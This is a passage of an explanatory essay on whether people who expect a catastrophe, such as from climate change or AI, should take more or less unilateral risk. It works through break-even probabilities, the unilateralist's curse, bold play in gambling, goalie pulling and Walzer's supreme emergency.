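# Whether expecting catastrophe should make people more or less willing to take unilateral risks

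## The question and the ideas it needs

People who expect a catastrophe can sometimes take drastic action against it on their own. Philosophers, AI researchers and their critics disagree about whether expecting the catastrophe gives such people a reason to act or a reason to hold back. Suppose a dozen engineers conclude that there is an 80% chance that a warming climate will bring down civilisation within decades. They have aircraft and enough sulphate aerosol to cool the planet, but no government has given them permission to spray it. They estimate that if a collapse is coming, spraying has a 10% chance of averting it, and that if no collapse is coming, spraying has a 20% chance of causing one through failed monsoons and the wars that follow.

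One view is that the engineers should be more willing than other people to take the gamble, because they will probably lose everything anyway. The opposing view is that they should be less willing, because most of the future worth protecting lies in the case where their forecast is wrong, and in that case the danger comes from the spraying itself.

Both views came up in the replies to Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), an essay sceptical of government control of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, argued for regulation by saying "we have to try, because worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can). The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to all arguments of that form, quoting advice he credited to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, "If you think everything is doomed,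 you should try not to mess anything up." Kokotajlo answered that anyone who consistently rejects such arguments would also have to reject surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Neither regulation nor surgery is a clear case of acting alone, since a legislature has authority to regulate and a patient can consent to an operation. The engineers have neither authority nor consent, so the argument for surgery is not enough to justify their flight.

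The question is older than AI. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he reasoned that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. A state considering a first strike on a rival faces the same choice, as does a country considering cooling the climate by itself. Most of the recent argument concerns AI, because some people in that field think catastrophe is very likely; Ngo's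 reply mentions a group who put the chance above 80%.

In this debate, a pessimist is anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely unless something changes, whatever their temperament. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), rejects the label in its everyday sense. Yudkowsky and Soares see themselves as neither optimists nor pessimists by disposition, and they are more hopeful than average about some other technologies.

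### What makes an act unilateral

Unilateral action is an act with large effects on others which somebody takes without the agreement of those others, or of a body entitled to decide for them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses a similar test, the consent of society at large. Headcount does not settle the matter. Twelve engineers who all agree with one another still act unilaterally, while a single pilot who sprays under a treaty that every affected country has signed does not. The range is wide:

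- A magazine publishes a dangerous discovery. In the late 1970s staff at the *Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and printed it, at a time when probably only four governments knew it and all four had kept it secret.
- A country cools the climate after nineteen others with the same technology have decided against doing so.
- Entrepreneurs found a company to build a technology they fear, hoping to get there before someone less careful.
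- A saboteur wrecks the equipment of a laboratory whose work she believes will start a pandemic.
- A state bombs a rival's weapons factory before the rival has attacked anyone.

The *Progressive* and the climate scenario come from Bostrom and colleagues. Founding a company is the least obvious example on the list, because it is lawful and looks like ordinary business. A commenter under *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* traces OpenAI to the belief that a single project, safe and clever enough to get things right, should win the race. The commenter thinks such plans come from focusing on the most hopeless scenarios, and that less hopeless ones favour more collaborative plans that fail more gracefully. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the same supplement as the page on pessimism, gives a less high-minded explanation of why people build what they fear. It says they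 assume someone else will build it if they do not, and that an engineer can expect everyone to die while thinking her own job hardly changes the odds. The page acknowledges that such explanations oversimplify human psychology.

People can disagree about whether an act is unilateral because they disagree about who is entitled to decide. A government may decide a great deal for its own citizens, but if it releases aerosols to cool the climate, it affects everyone. The blog post *AI doomers will doom us* attacks Yudkowsky for favouring air strikes on data centres even at the risk of nuclear war, which the blogger thinks might doom humanity before any AI could. Yudkowsky proposed the strikes to enforce an international agreement against countries outside it, so they would be unilateral only if the signatories have no right to decide for those countries.

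A refusal can also be unilateral. Bostrom and colleagues include the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution that all the others support. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. So a person who stops everyone else from using a remedy may be as much a unilateralist as the person who uses it. In unilateral restraint, by contrast, a company or country stops or holds back while others continue, and leaves them free to do so.

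A pivotal act is a single act, usually by one group, large enough to put humanity on a safe course. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it, because the person who most overestimates its value can go ahead alone. Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy called the principle of conformity, under which people in that position should be less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse.

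### Three meanings of risk

When people call an act risky, they may mean that its possible outcomes vary widely, that it could leave the world worse off than doing nothing would, or that it breaks the law or ordinary morality. The engineers' flight is risky in all three senses, which makes them easy to confuse.

An action can have widely varying possible outcomes without risking harm. If a foundation puts idle money into one vaccine that is unlikely to work, it will either achieve a great deal or leave the world as it was. A pessimist can fairly easily justify such long shots, since there is little reason to choose a cautious plan that nearly always ends in catastrophe.

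An act can cause harm without looking bold or wicked. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, and Bostrom and colleagues quote him as saying that a few of them "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a similar problem in AI safety. In remarks collected in *Quotes*, he worries both about AIs taking over the world and about the wrong humans doing so, and he notes that a measure against one danger can worsen the other. He adds that a person can do excellent safety work and still cause net harm just by annoying the wrong colleague at the wrong time.

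Finally, a breach may involve hardly any danger, as when a clerk forges a colleague's signature on a harmless form.

The distinction matters because an expectation of catastrophe bears differently on each kind of risk. If the world is probably lost, a reckless act has less left to destroy, which is a reason to tolerate some chance of harm. But that is no reason to think that sabotage works, and whether it excuses a crime depends on one's moral theory as well as on the forecast. A pessimist could consistently back every lawful long shot and refuse every crime. People who would never break into a laboratory may still found a company whose product, if their fears are sound, could do far more damage than a break-in.

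### Probability, odds and expected value

A probability of 80% means that the event happens in four cases out of five. Odds express the same judgment as the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, adding 1 to the log odds doubles the odds. The log odds are 0 for a probability of 50%, 2 for 80% and −2 for 20%.

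The log odds scale stretches the ends of the probability range. Going from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 49, slightly more than a doubling, and moves the log odds by about one step. Going from 50% to 51% moves them by about a seventeenth of a step. Someone who counts lives would value both changes equally, because each saves the world in one extra case out of a hundred. A pessimist who measures progress in log odds would value the first far more, and so would rank efforts differently from someone who counts percentage points.

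The engineers' decision starts from the baseline probability, which is the chance of catastrophe if nobody takes the risky act. Public estimates rarely isolate this figure. People in AI circles trade figures for "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster, and *Doom as a bad method not a utopia* criticizes the phrase for implying that AI as such carries one fixed chance of doom. The chance depends on the route, such as whether developers reach advanced AI by scaling up today's language models. Speakers usually mean the chance on the current trajectory, but leave it unclear whether that trajectory includes their own actions. If the engineers' 80% already allows for the possibility that they will fly, it is not a baseline and they cannot use it to judge the flight.

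The act's rescue chance is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, here 10%. Its harm chance is the chance that it causes a catastrophe that would otherwise not have happened, here 20%. With a baseline of 80%, the flight prevents a catastrophe in 8 cases out of 100 (a tenth of 80) and causes one in 4 (a fifth of 20), so the chance of survival rises from 20% to 24%. For someone whose baseline is 10%, the same flight prevents a catastrophe in 1 case and causes one in 18, so the chance of survival falls from 90% to 73%. The break-even probability is the baseline at which these two effects cancel, and above it the act raises the chance of survival. For this flight it is two thirds.

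Two people can thus agree about everything the act would do and still disagree about whether it would reduce the danger or add to it. Ngo described such a disagreement over AI policy. He wrote that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% had been natural allies of people who put it above 80%. But he thought the regulation that the more pessimistic group considers sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe.

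Expected value extends the calculation to outcomes that differ in worth, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The answer depends on what one counts. In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett, who cares especially about people now alive, counted the deaths that occur during a one-year pause in AI against the pause, because he assumed that advanced AI could prevent them. About 0.7% of people die each year, so by his reasoning a pause would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by at least 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted the figure for people who focus on the present generation, and guessed that a well-timed pause would raise the chance by ten percentage points or more. Someone who also counts future generations would require a far smaller improvement.

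Some people doubt that we should maximise expected value when the whole world is at stake. *In extremely high stakes scenarios it's ok not to maximise* describes a button that will almost certainly destroy the world but might make it more than ten thousand times better. A strict maximiser could have to press it, and press it again if the world survived. The usual defence of maximising relies on repetition. A 1% chance of $1,000 beats a 90% chance of $1 because a hundred such bets earn about $1,000 on average, compared with about $90. The post says the assumptions behind maximising don't hold for the button, and the defence from repetition does look weak there, since nobody could play another round after losing the world. The engineers' flight is a much milder gamble, and it improves the odds of survival if their figures are right. The doubt applies more strongly to acts that risk survival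 to make a good future better.

### Two kinds of probability

The engineers' 80% may be an own-model probability, which is what their climate model and arguments imply when taken at face value. Or it may be an all-things-considered probability, which is what they believe after allowing for error and for other people's disagreement.

Suppose the chief engineer gives her arguments an even chance of being sound. If they are sound, the baseline is 80%, and if they are not, she would accept her critics' 10%. Her all-things-considered probability is the average, 45%, even though she has not withdrawn any of her arguments. That is well below the break-even probability of two thirds, so the flight would lower the chance of survival, from 55% to 48.5%.

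Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have a related term. *Independent impression*, an entry in their online forum's encyclopedia, defines it as a belief formed without deferring to the beliefs of others. The idea goes back to a comment by Rolf Nelson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and came into wider use around 2017. At about that time, according to the entry, Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". An own-model probability leaves out slightly more than an independent impression does, because it also excludes the doubts a person can have about her own reasoning without deferring to anyone.

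People have good reason to report own-model figures, because if everyone reports only a figure already adjusted towards everyone else's, a group can end up confident on the basis of very little independent thought. But the two kinds of figure are easy to confuse when repeated out of context. Two campaigners may both say 80%, one meaning the probability her own arguments imply and the other the probability she would bet on, and they may have quite different reasons to board the aircraft.

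## The argument that likely catastrophe justifies risk

Kokotajlo defended regulation on the ground that the world is even more doomed without it. The same reasoning can defend almost any drastic act, including the engineers' flight. In full, it has four premises:

1. Unless someone takes drastic action, people will very probably lose nearly everything they value.
2. A particular risky act has a real chance of preventing that loss.
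3. No safer option has a comparable chance.
4. The act puts nothing else of comparable weight at risk.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has a strong reason to act, with or without permission. But each premise is a matter of degree, and how much risk is justified when catastrophe is likely depends on the specific estimates.

### The break-even rule

Let d be the baseline probability, s the rescue chance and h the harm chance. As in the engineers' case, the difference the act makes is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one:

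change in the chance of survival = d·s − (1 − d)·h

This is zero when d equals h/(h + s), the break-even probability. If an act has a 5% chance of rescue and a 20% chance of harm, the break-even probability is 20/25, or 80%.

| Baseline probability of catastrophe | Survival without the act | Survival with the act | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 72.5% | −17.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 42.5% | −7.5 |
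| 80% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 8.75% | +3.75 |
| 99% | 1% | 5.75% | +4.75 |

At a baseline of 95%, the act prevents a catastrophe in 4.75 cases out of 100 and causes one in 1 case.

The act improves the chance of survival whenever the odds of catastrophe without it are greater than h divided by s. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, can accept an act that is up to nineteen times as likely to wreck a safe world as to rescue a doomed one. Someone who puts it at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, can accept the act only if it is more than nine times as likely to rescue a doomed world as to wreck a safe one.

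A convinced pessimist therefore has little reason to worry about the chance that the act does harm. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and the act has a 5% chance of preventing it, the act would break even if it were 95% certain to destroy a world that was otherwise safe. Mistakes about the chance of rescue matter much more to her. If that chance is really 1%, the whole gain disappears, even if her forecast and her estimate of harm are both right.

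### Why being behind favours boldness

The rule covers a single act, but people who fear a catastrophe usually have a series of choices and could make many cautious attempts instead of one desperate one. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a similar choice in a 1965 book on gambling. In Shepp's (2009) retelling, the mafia will kill a gambler unless he repays a debt in full. He has only part of the money and can get the rest only at a casino whose bets favour the house.

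Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an exposition of that book, compares two ways of playing. A timid player stakes one unit at a time. A bold player stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach her target if that is less. Suppose a player has 10 units, needs 20, and has a 45% chance of winning each even-money bet. Bold play settles the matter in one bet, so it succeeds 45% of the time. For timid play, Siegrist derives the chance of success as

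((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

where x is the money she starts with, a is her target, p is her chance of winning a bet and q is her chance of losing it. With these numbers it is about 12%. The same formula covers intermediate stakes, if x and a count stakes instead of units.

| Stake per bet | Success if each bet wins 45% of the time | Success if each bet wins 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 12% | 88% |
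| 2 units | 27% | 73% |
| 5 units | 40% | 60% |
| 10 units | 45% | 55% |

In the 45% casino, the player loses an average of a tenth of each unit she stakes, so she does best by staking as little as possible in total. By Siegrist's formula for the length of play, the timid player makes about 76 one-unit bets on average and loses about 7.6 of her 10 units. The bold player stakes all 10 units once and loses 1 on average.

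In the 55% casino, the odds favor the player, so she does best by making as many bets as possible. Bold play reduces her chance of success from 88% to 55%, a loss of 33 percentage points, which is exactly what it gains her in the 45% casino. If she plays boldly because she mistakes the 55% casino for the 45% one, her chance of success falls by as much as it would have risen had she been right.

Siegrist proves that no strategy beats bold play when the bets are unfair, and that none beats timid play when the bets are fair or favorable and must be in whole units. *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Dubins, 1998) extends the result on timid play to games where the chance of winning varies with the player's money but is never below one half.

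The player is equally far from her target in both casinos, so being behind does not by itself justify betting everything. She should do that only if ordinary play tends to lose. Similarly, a pessimist would have to believe that the danger is growing despite patient, ordinary efforts. That is a stronger claim than that the world is in danger, since someone could accept a high baseline probability of catastrophe while thinking that research and diplomacy are slowly reducing it.

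Siegrist describes strategies for an unfair casino that succeed exactly as often as bold play but don't always require the largest bet. For example, a player with 12 units who needs 20 can stake 2 instead of 8, and stake everything only if she drops to 10. If the casino limits the size of bets, bold play is sometimes not the best strategy, according to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*.

### Pulling the goalkeeper

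An ice hockey coach whose team is losing late in a game can swap the goalkeeper for an extra attacker, which makes a goal more likely at both ends. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, calculated when coaches should do this, using data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team had a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team pulled its goalkeeper, its own chance rose to 1.97% and its opponents' to 4.30%.

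Those rates imply that pulling the goalkeeper for the last minute raises a team's chance of scoring the next goal from about 4% to about 10%, and its opponents' chance from about 4% to about 22%. This worsens the team's expected goal difference. But a team gets no points whether it loses by one goal or two, so a team that is about to lose risks very little.

Asness and Brown worked backwards from the final ten seconds, comparing the league points a team could expect with and without its goalkeeper at each step. They found that a team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals down with 13 minutes left. Coaches usually wait until the last minute or so. Compared with never pulling the goalkeeper, the best policy gains a team about 0.05 points a game, or about four over an 82-game season. In 2015–16, four more points would have put either of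 two eliminated teams into the playoffs.

The advice does not depend on very precise figures. An earlier draft of the paper used scoring rates that were much too low, and correcting them moved the recommended time for a team one goal down by only half a minute. If the extra attacker were a quarter less effective than Asness and Brown estimate, the coach should still pull the goalie with about four minutes left. Other researchers have recommended different times, many between two and four minutes before the end, but Asness and Brown report that all of them favour pulling the goalie earlier than coaches usually do.

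Asness and Brown blame coaches' delay in pulling the goalkeeper partly on reputation. Everyone criticises a coach who does it with ten minutes left and loses 5–0, while a coach who waits and loses 2–1 can say that his team played hard and was unlucky. If people who foresee a catastrophe face similar pressure, they may be too slow to take risks that their own estimates justify.

But a hockey coach has advantages that the engineers lack. He can see from the score that his team is losing, while they have only a forecast. The league has given him the authority to decide, and he can put the goalkeeper back if his team equalises. Researchers also have data from more than 2,000 minutes of play with one goalkeeper off the ice, but they have none from civilisations that have taken the engineers' gamble.

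### Whether the act would work

Even if a catastrophe is likely, there may be no good reason to take a risk to prevent it, because the act may have almost no chance of working. In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money in return for a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Critics sometimes dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, and some defenders reply that it cannot be one because the chance of disaster is high. Thornley (2026) rejects that reply in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell, and that a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger is almost certainly lying.

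Thornley argues that people should ask how likely they are to avert the catastrophe, rather than how likely it is to happen. He is fairly hopeful about their chances with AI, because he thinks his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, so a small chance of success does not by itself make an effort absurd.

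One commenter on Thornley's post points out that "we" can mean a person or a whole society. If disaster is likely, the United States government could probably do something about it, but it is much less safe to assume that a particular individual could. Another commenter argues that many tiny contributions can add up to a large reduction in risk, so it would be a mistake for everyone to refuse to contribute because each contribution is tiny.

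This second argument supports research and campaigning more than lone sabotage. If ten thousand people each take a small chance of causing a disaster, those chances add up too. When the chances of rescue and harm are both tiny, whether the act helps still depends on their ratio. A break-in with a 1 in 10,000 chance of rescue and a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm has a break-even probability of about 91%.

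The reasons for expecting a catastrophe can also be reasons for expecting a unilateral act to prevent it to fail. Suppose ten laboratories are about to release the same deadly pathogen. The danger is extreme because there are so many laboratories, which is also why a saboteur who wrecks one achieves very little. If she hears of ten more laboratories and therefore thinks catastrophe more likely, she should also think her sabotage less likely to prevent it.

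The act also has to be better than the safer options, which can be preferable even if they are less likely to prevent catastrophe. If the baseline chance of catastrophe is 95%, an act with a 5% rescue chance and a 20% harm chance adds 3.75 percentage points to the chance of survival. A harmless alternative with a 4% rescue chance adds 3.8. The alternatives include asking for permission first and carrying out the same drastic act jointly with others, as some people propose for pivotal acts. Card players advise someone who is losing to "play to your outs", meaning to plan around the few cards that could still save the game. Following that advice here means considering every option that could still prevent catastrophe, including the less dramatic ones.

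### What else the act puts at risk

The break-even rule treats every catastrophe as a total loss, but many are not. If a climate collapse would kill a third of humanity, the engineers could still make matters much worse by causing monsoon failures that kill another third, even if their forecast is right. A reckless act this summer could also take thirty years of life from people who would otherwise die in a catastrophe thirty years from now.

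A pessimist also needs a moral argument to justify an act that is ordinarily wrong. The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers one in his account of "supreme emergency". Just war theory forbids soldiers to deliberately attack civilians. According to *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund 2011), Walzer makes an exception for a nation fighting a just war, which may attack enemy civilians indiscriminately if that is genuinely necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. The usual example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the early 1940s.

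The danger has to be grave and imminent. A terrible defeat decades away does not qualify, because there is still time to try something else, and neither does the imminent loss of a minor province. Even when both conditions hold, Walzer thinks that leaders who break the rule protecting civilians are guilty of a wrong. Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, though, that some just war theorists think nothing can override this rule.

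The engineers would struggle to meet these conditions. They expect a collapse within decades, which is grave but perhaps not imminent. The exception also concerns attacks on the people of an enemy state, and the farmers who depend on the monsoon have threatened nobody. Someone who expected a catastrophe next year could more easily argue that the threat was imminent, but would still have to show that the act was necessary.

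Another objection is that the person who claims an emergency usually also decides whether there is one. If sincere belief is enough, anyone frightened enough could use the exception. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that a nation's enemies could also appeal to it. Two groups could each believe that the other was about to destroy the world, and both would then be permitted to strike.

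Walzer says in *Just and Unjust Wars* that fear alone does not give a state the right to strike first. The enemy must clearly intend to injure the state and be actively preparing to do so, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel's first strike against Egypt in 1967 met this test. He considers Israel's fear justified partly because foreign observers readily agreed that Israel was in danger.

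Walzer accepts that political leaders have to make such judgments themselves, and says that other people then evaluate what they did. That later evaluation is some check on a government that starts an ordinary war, but a much weaker one on someone whose mistake could end civilisation, since there may be nobody left to evaluate it. A pessimist who wants to meet the objection before acting could seek the kind of outside agreement that Walzer found in 1967, though people who act alone often do so because they cannot get it.

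Some critics worry more about the effects of allowing exceptions than about any particular emergency. In a passage on war in general, quoted by Mises Daily, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady argues that war should be limited to cases where its justification is "obvious and overwhelming". He thinks this would probably have better consequences than allowing more justifications, which people could easily misinterpret or abuse. Lund defends Walzer's exception as tightly limited, but tighter limits also mean that fewer pessimists can use it. A forecast that only the pessimists accept is unlikely to meet Coady's standard.

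### How much survival is worth

The argument assumes that preventing a catastrophe is worth almost any sacrifice, but prevention is worth less if the world then faces another catastrophe just as dangerous.

The philosopher David Thorstad analyses this with a model he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

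v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, compared with nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%. A pessimist who expects high risk in every century should therefore value the future much less than an optimist does.

In this model, surviving the present century is worth v/r, because the survivors get the value of this century plus the expected value of later ones. When the baseline chance of survival is 95%, the act adds 3.75 percentage points to it. That gain is worth about a fifth of one century if the risk in each later century is 20%, but 37.5 centuries if the later risk is 0.1%. An act that kills millions of people or installs a dictatorship might well destroy more than a fifth of a century's value, so a pessimist about all future centuries cannot assume that survival outweighs everything else.

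Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing the risk of extinction is astronomically more valuable than other good causes, such as reducing poverty. He is not writing about unilateral action. He finds that halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk starts at 20% or 2%. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher.

A pessimist can avoid this result by believing that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 20 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries instead, the same cut would be worth about 0.4 of a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

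Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. According to Harris's summary, Thorstad's later paper *High risk, low reward* rejects three reasons for expecting it to: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets. He thinks settlement, for example, would do little against engineered pandemics or misaligned AI. One commenter on the summary objects that Thorstad omits the main reason people believe in a time of perils, which is that AGI could make the world permanently safe. Another replies that this idea is popular only in a few subcultures and remains unproven. A pessimist who wants to justify a desperate act by the value of the distant future needs some reason to expect the danger to pass, and so has to be optimistic about what comes after the catastrophe.

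Recurring risk changes the break-even probability only if a rescued world's future would differ in length from that of a world that was safe all along. Suppose a rescued world would still face a 20% risk in every later century, while a world that never needed rescuing would face only 0.1%. Then the safe world's survival is worth 200 times as much as the rescued world's. For the act with a 5% rescue chance and a 20% harm chance, the break-even probability rises from 80% to about 99.9%.

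## The argument that mistaken pessimists are the main danger

A pessimist applies the break-even rule to her own estimates, which may be wrong. When many people could take the same drastic action, those who take it will tend to be the ones whose estimates err most in its favour. Someone who badly overestimates the chance of catastrophe is therefore likely to act. If this happens often enough, drastic actions could do more damage than the dangers they are meant to prevent.

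### How the curse works

The argument rests on the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, a working version of the 2016 paper, derive it from a model with four assumptions:

1. Each of N people can take an act alone, and its effects are the same whoever takes it.
2. The act has a true value V*, its contribution to the common good, which nobody knows.
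3. Each person estimates that value with a random error. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too high as too low.
4. Everyone cares only about the common good, and each person acts if her own estimate is above zero.

Suppose V* is negative, so that the act should not happen. It fails to happen only if all N people correctly put its value below zero. If F(x) is the chance that a person's error is no greater than x, then

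chance that somebody acts = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and 1. A person wrongly acts if she overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that four people all refrain is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about a half, so the chance that at least one acts is also about a half. That chance rises to 82% with ten people and 97% with twenty.

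This problem arises even when each judge is reliable. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organisations that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems that might have morally significant minds. Each has a 90% chance of judging correctly whether a proposal would help. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will mistake a harmful proposal for a helpful one.

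Extra people do much less good when the act is worth taking than harm when it is not. If the true value is +1, a single person would act 84% of the time. With five people, the act fails to happen only if all five underestimate its value by more than 1, which has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The curse is also weaker for terrible ideas than for moderately bad ones, because fewer people mistake a terrible idea for a good one. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one of five people acts is about 11%.

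Nobody in the model is selfish, and people's estimates are right on average. If people tend to overrate an act, someone may well take it by mistake even when only one person is deciding, but Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. They think the curse is most severe for irreversible acts. It still does some harm when an act can be undone, because people waste resources undoing it and may waste more in a struggle with those who want to do it again.

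Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for a plot of land whose oil is worth the same to all of them. Their estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate wins, and it has probably overestimated the oil and paid too much. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely. The winner of an auction bears the loss itself, whereas a mistaken unilateral act harms everyone.

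### What this means for pessimists

Bostrom and colleagues do not apply their model to people who expect a catastrophe. But people who are pessimistic about the world are often optimistic about drastic remedies. If several groups agree on how likely an act is to avert a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and on how likely it is to cause harm, the group that thinks catastrophe is most likely without the act will be the most willing to take it.

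Suppose each group takes the earlier act, with its 5% rescue chance and 20% harm chance, if it estimates the baseline at above the break-even probability of 80%. Suppose also that the groups' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 in natural log odds, where 50% is 0 and 80% is about 1.39. If the right baseline is 50%, about two thirds of groups will estimate it at between 27% and 73%, and a group will act only if its estimate is too high by more than 1.39 in log odds.

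| Right baseline | Effect of the act on survival, in percentage points | Chance that one group acts | Chance that at least one of five acts | Chance that at least one of twenty acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −12.5 | 1% | 6% | 23% |
| 50% | −7.5 | 8% | 35% | 82% |
| 70% | −2.5 | 29% | 83% | over 99% |
| 90% | +2.5 | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

When the right baseline is 50%, having five groups instead of one lowers the chance of survival by an average of two percentage points, because it raises the chance of a mistake from 8% to 35% and a mistake lowers the chance of survival by 7.5 points. When the right baseline is 90%, having five groups raises the chance of survival by only about half a point, because a single group would probably have acted anyway. The calculation assumes that a second group's act would do no further harm. If each group could cause a separate disaster, having many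 groups would be even more dangerous.

These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If all the groups make the same error, because they rely on the same flawed climate model, they all act or all hold back, and the chance that anyone acts stays near 8% however many groups there are. If half the variance of each group's error is shared, the chance for twenty groups is about 46%.

Pessimists often read the same books and talk to one another, so twenty pessimistic groups probably have far fewer than twenty independent opinions. This weakens the curse, but it also makes their agreement poor evidence that they are right. A pessimist who consults only other pessimists may become more confident in a mistake they all share.

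### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways of following their principle of conformity, which suit different situations.

The simplest remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Sometimes this is impossible, because the people who could act don't know of one another or because explaining a dangerous discovery would give it away. They may also disagree after a full discussion. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and each person's opinion is common knowledge among them, but few real disputes meet those conditions.

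People can allow for the curse even when they cannot talk to one another. A sensible bidder asks what the oil would probably be worth if every other company had made a lower estimate, and so bids less. Likewise, someone considering a drastic act can ask what it would probably be worth if she were the most enthusiastic of everyone able to take it. Her decision only matters if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably judged the act less favourably.

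Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be when good and bad acts are equally common and the true values of acts vary as much as people's errors in estimating them. If only one person can act, she should do so if she estimates the act's value to be above 0. If two people can act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. So an estimate that would justify acting when nobody else can act can be too low when three other people could also act.

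In the example of the pessimistic groups, if the right baseline is 50%, five groups could bring the chance of a mistake back down to 8% by requiring a baseline of about 89% instead of 80%. Twenty groups would need to require about 93%. These higher requirements rarely prevent action when the danger is real and the groups' errors are independent. If the right baseline is 90%, the chance that at least one of the five groups acts is still about 98%. But if all five make the same error, that chance is only 53%, compared with 79% under the 80% requirement.

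Working out the right amount of caution is hard, because other people may be cautious too. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers researchers who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Half of such papers are beneficial, and in one example each researcher's private impression is right 75% of the time. Suppose one of five researchers thinks the paper is beneficial. If the other four got the opposite impression, the chance that she is right is 1 in 28, so she should stay silent. But if the others reasoned the same way, they would stay silent whatever they thought of the paper. She would then learn nothing from their silence, so she should publish after all.

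The post's solution is for each researcher who likes the paper to publish it with a certain probability, about 15% when there are fifteen researchers. By its formulas, a harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows her own impression, but a beneficial paper now stays unpublished about 18% of the time. The researchers make the wrong choice about 30% of the time overall, which is worse than letting any one of them decide for the group. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

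A pessimist should therefore be careful about what she infers from other people's inaction. If nobody else has flown aircraft full of sulphate, that may be because other groups studied the idea and judged it harmful, which would be a good reason for the engineers not to fly either. But the other groups may have feared prison or been waiting for someone else to go first.

The third remedy is to defer to others in action while keeping one's own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide for everyone, would lift the curse. They prefer more sensible rules, such as following existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can adopt the rule of acting only if she thinks a majority would approve. After two studies raised fears about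 biological weapons, scientific journals adopted a custom of this kind, agreeing to screen risky papers and seek outside advice.

These remedies can be compared for five groups facing the 5% and 20% act, again assuming that their errors are independent:

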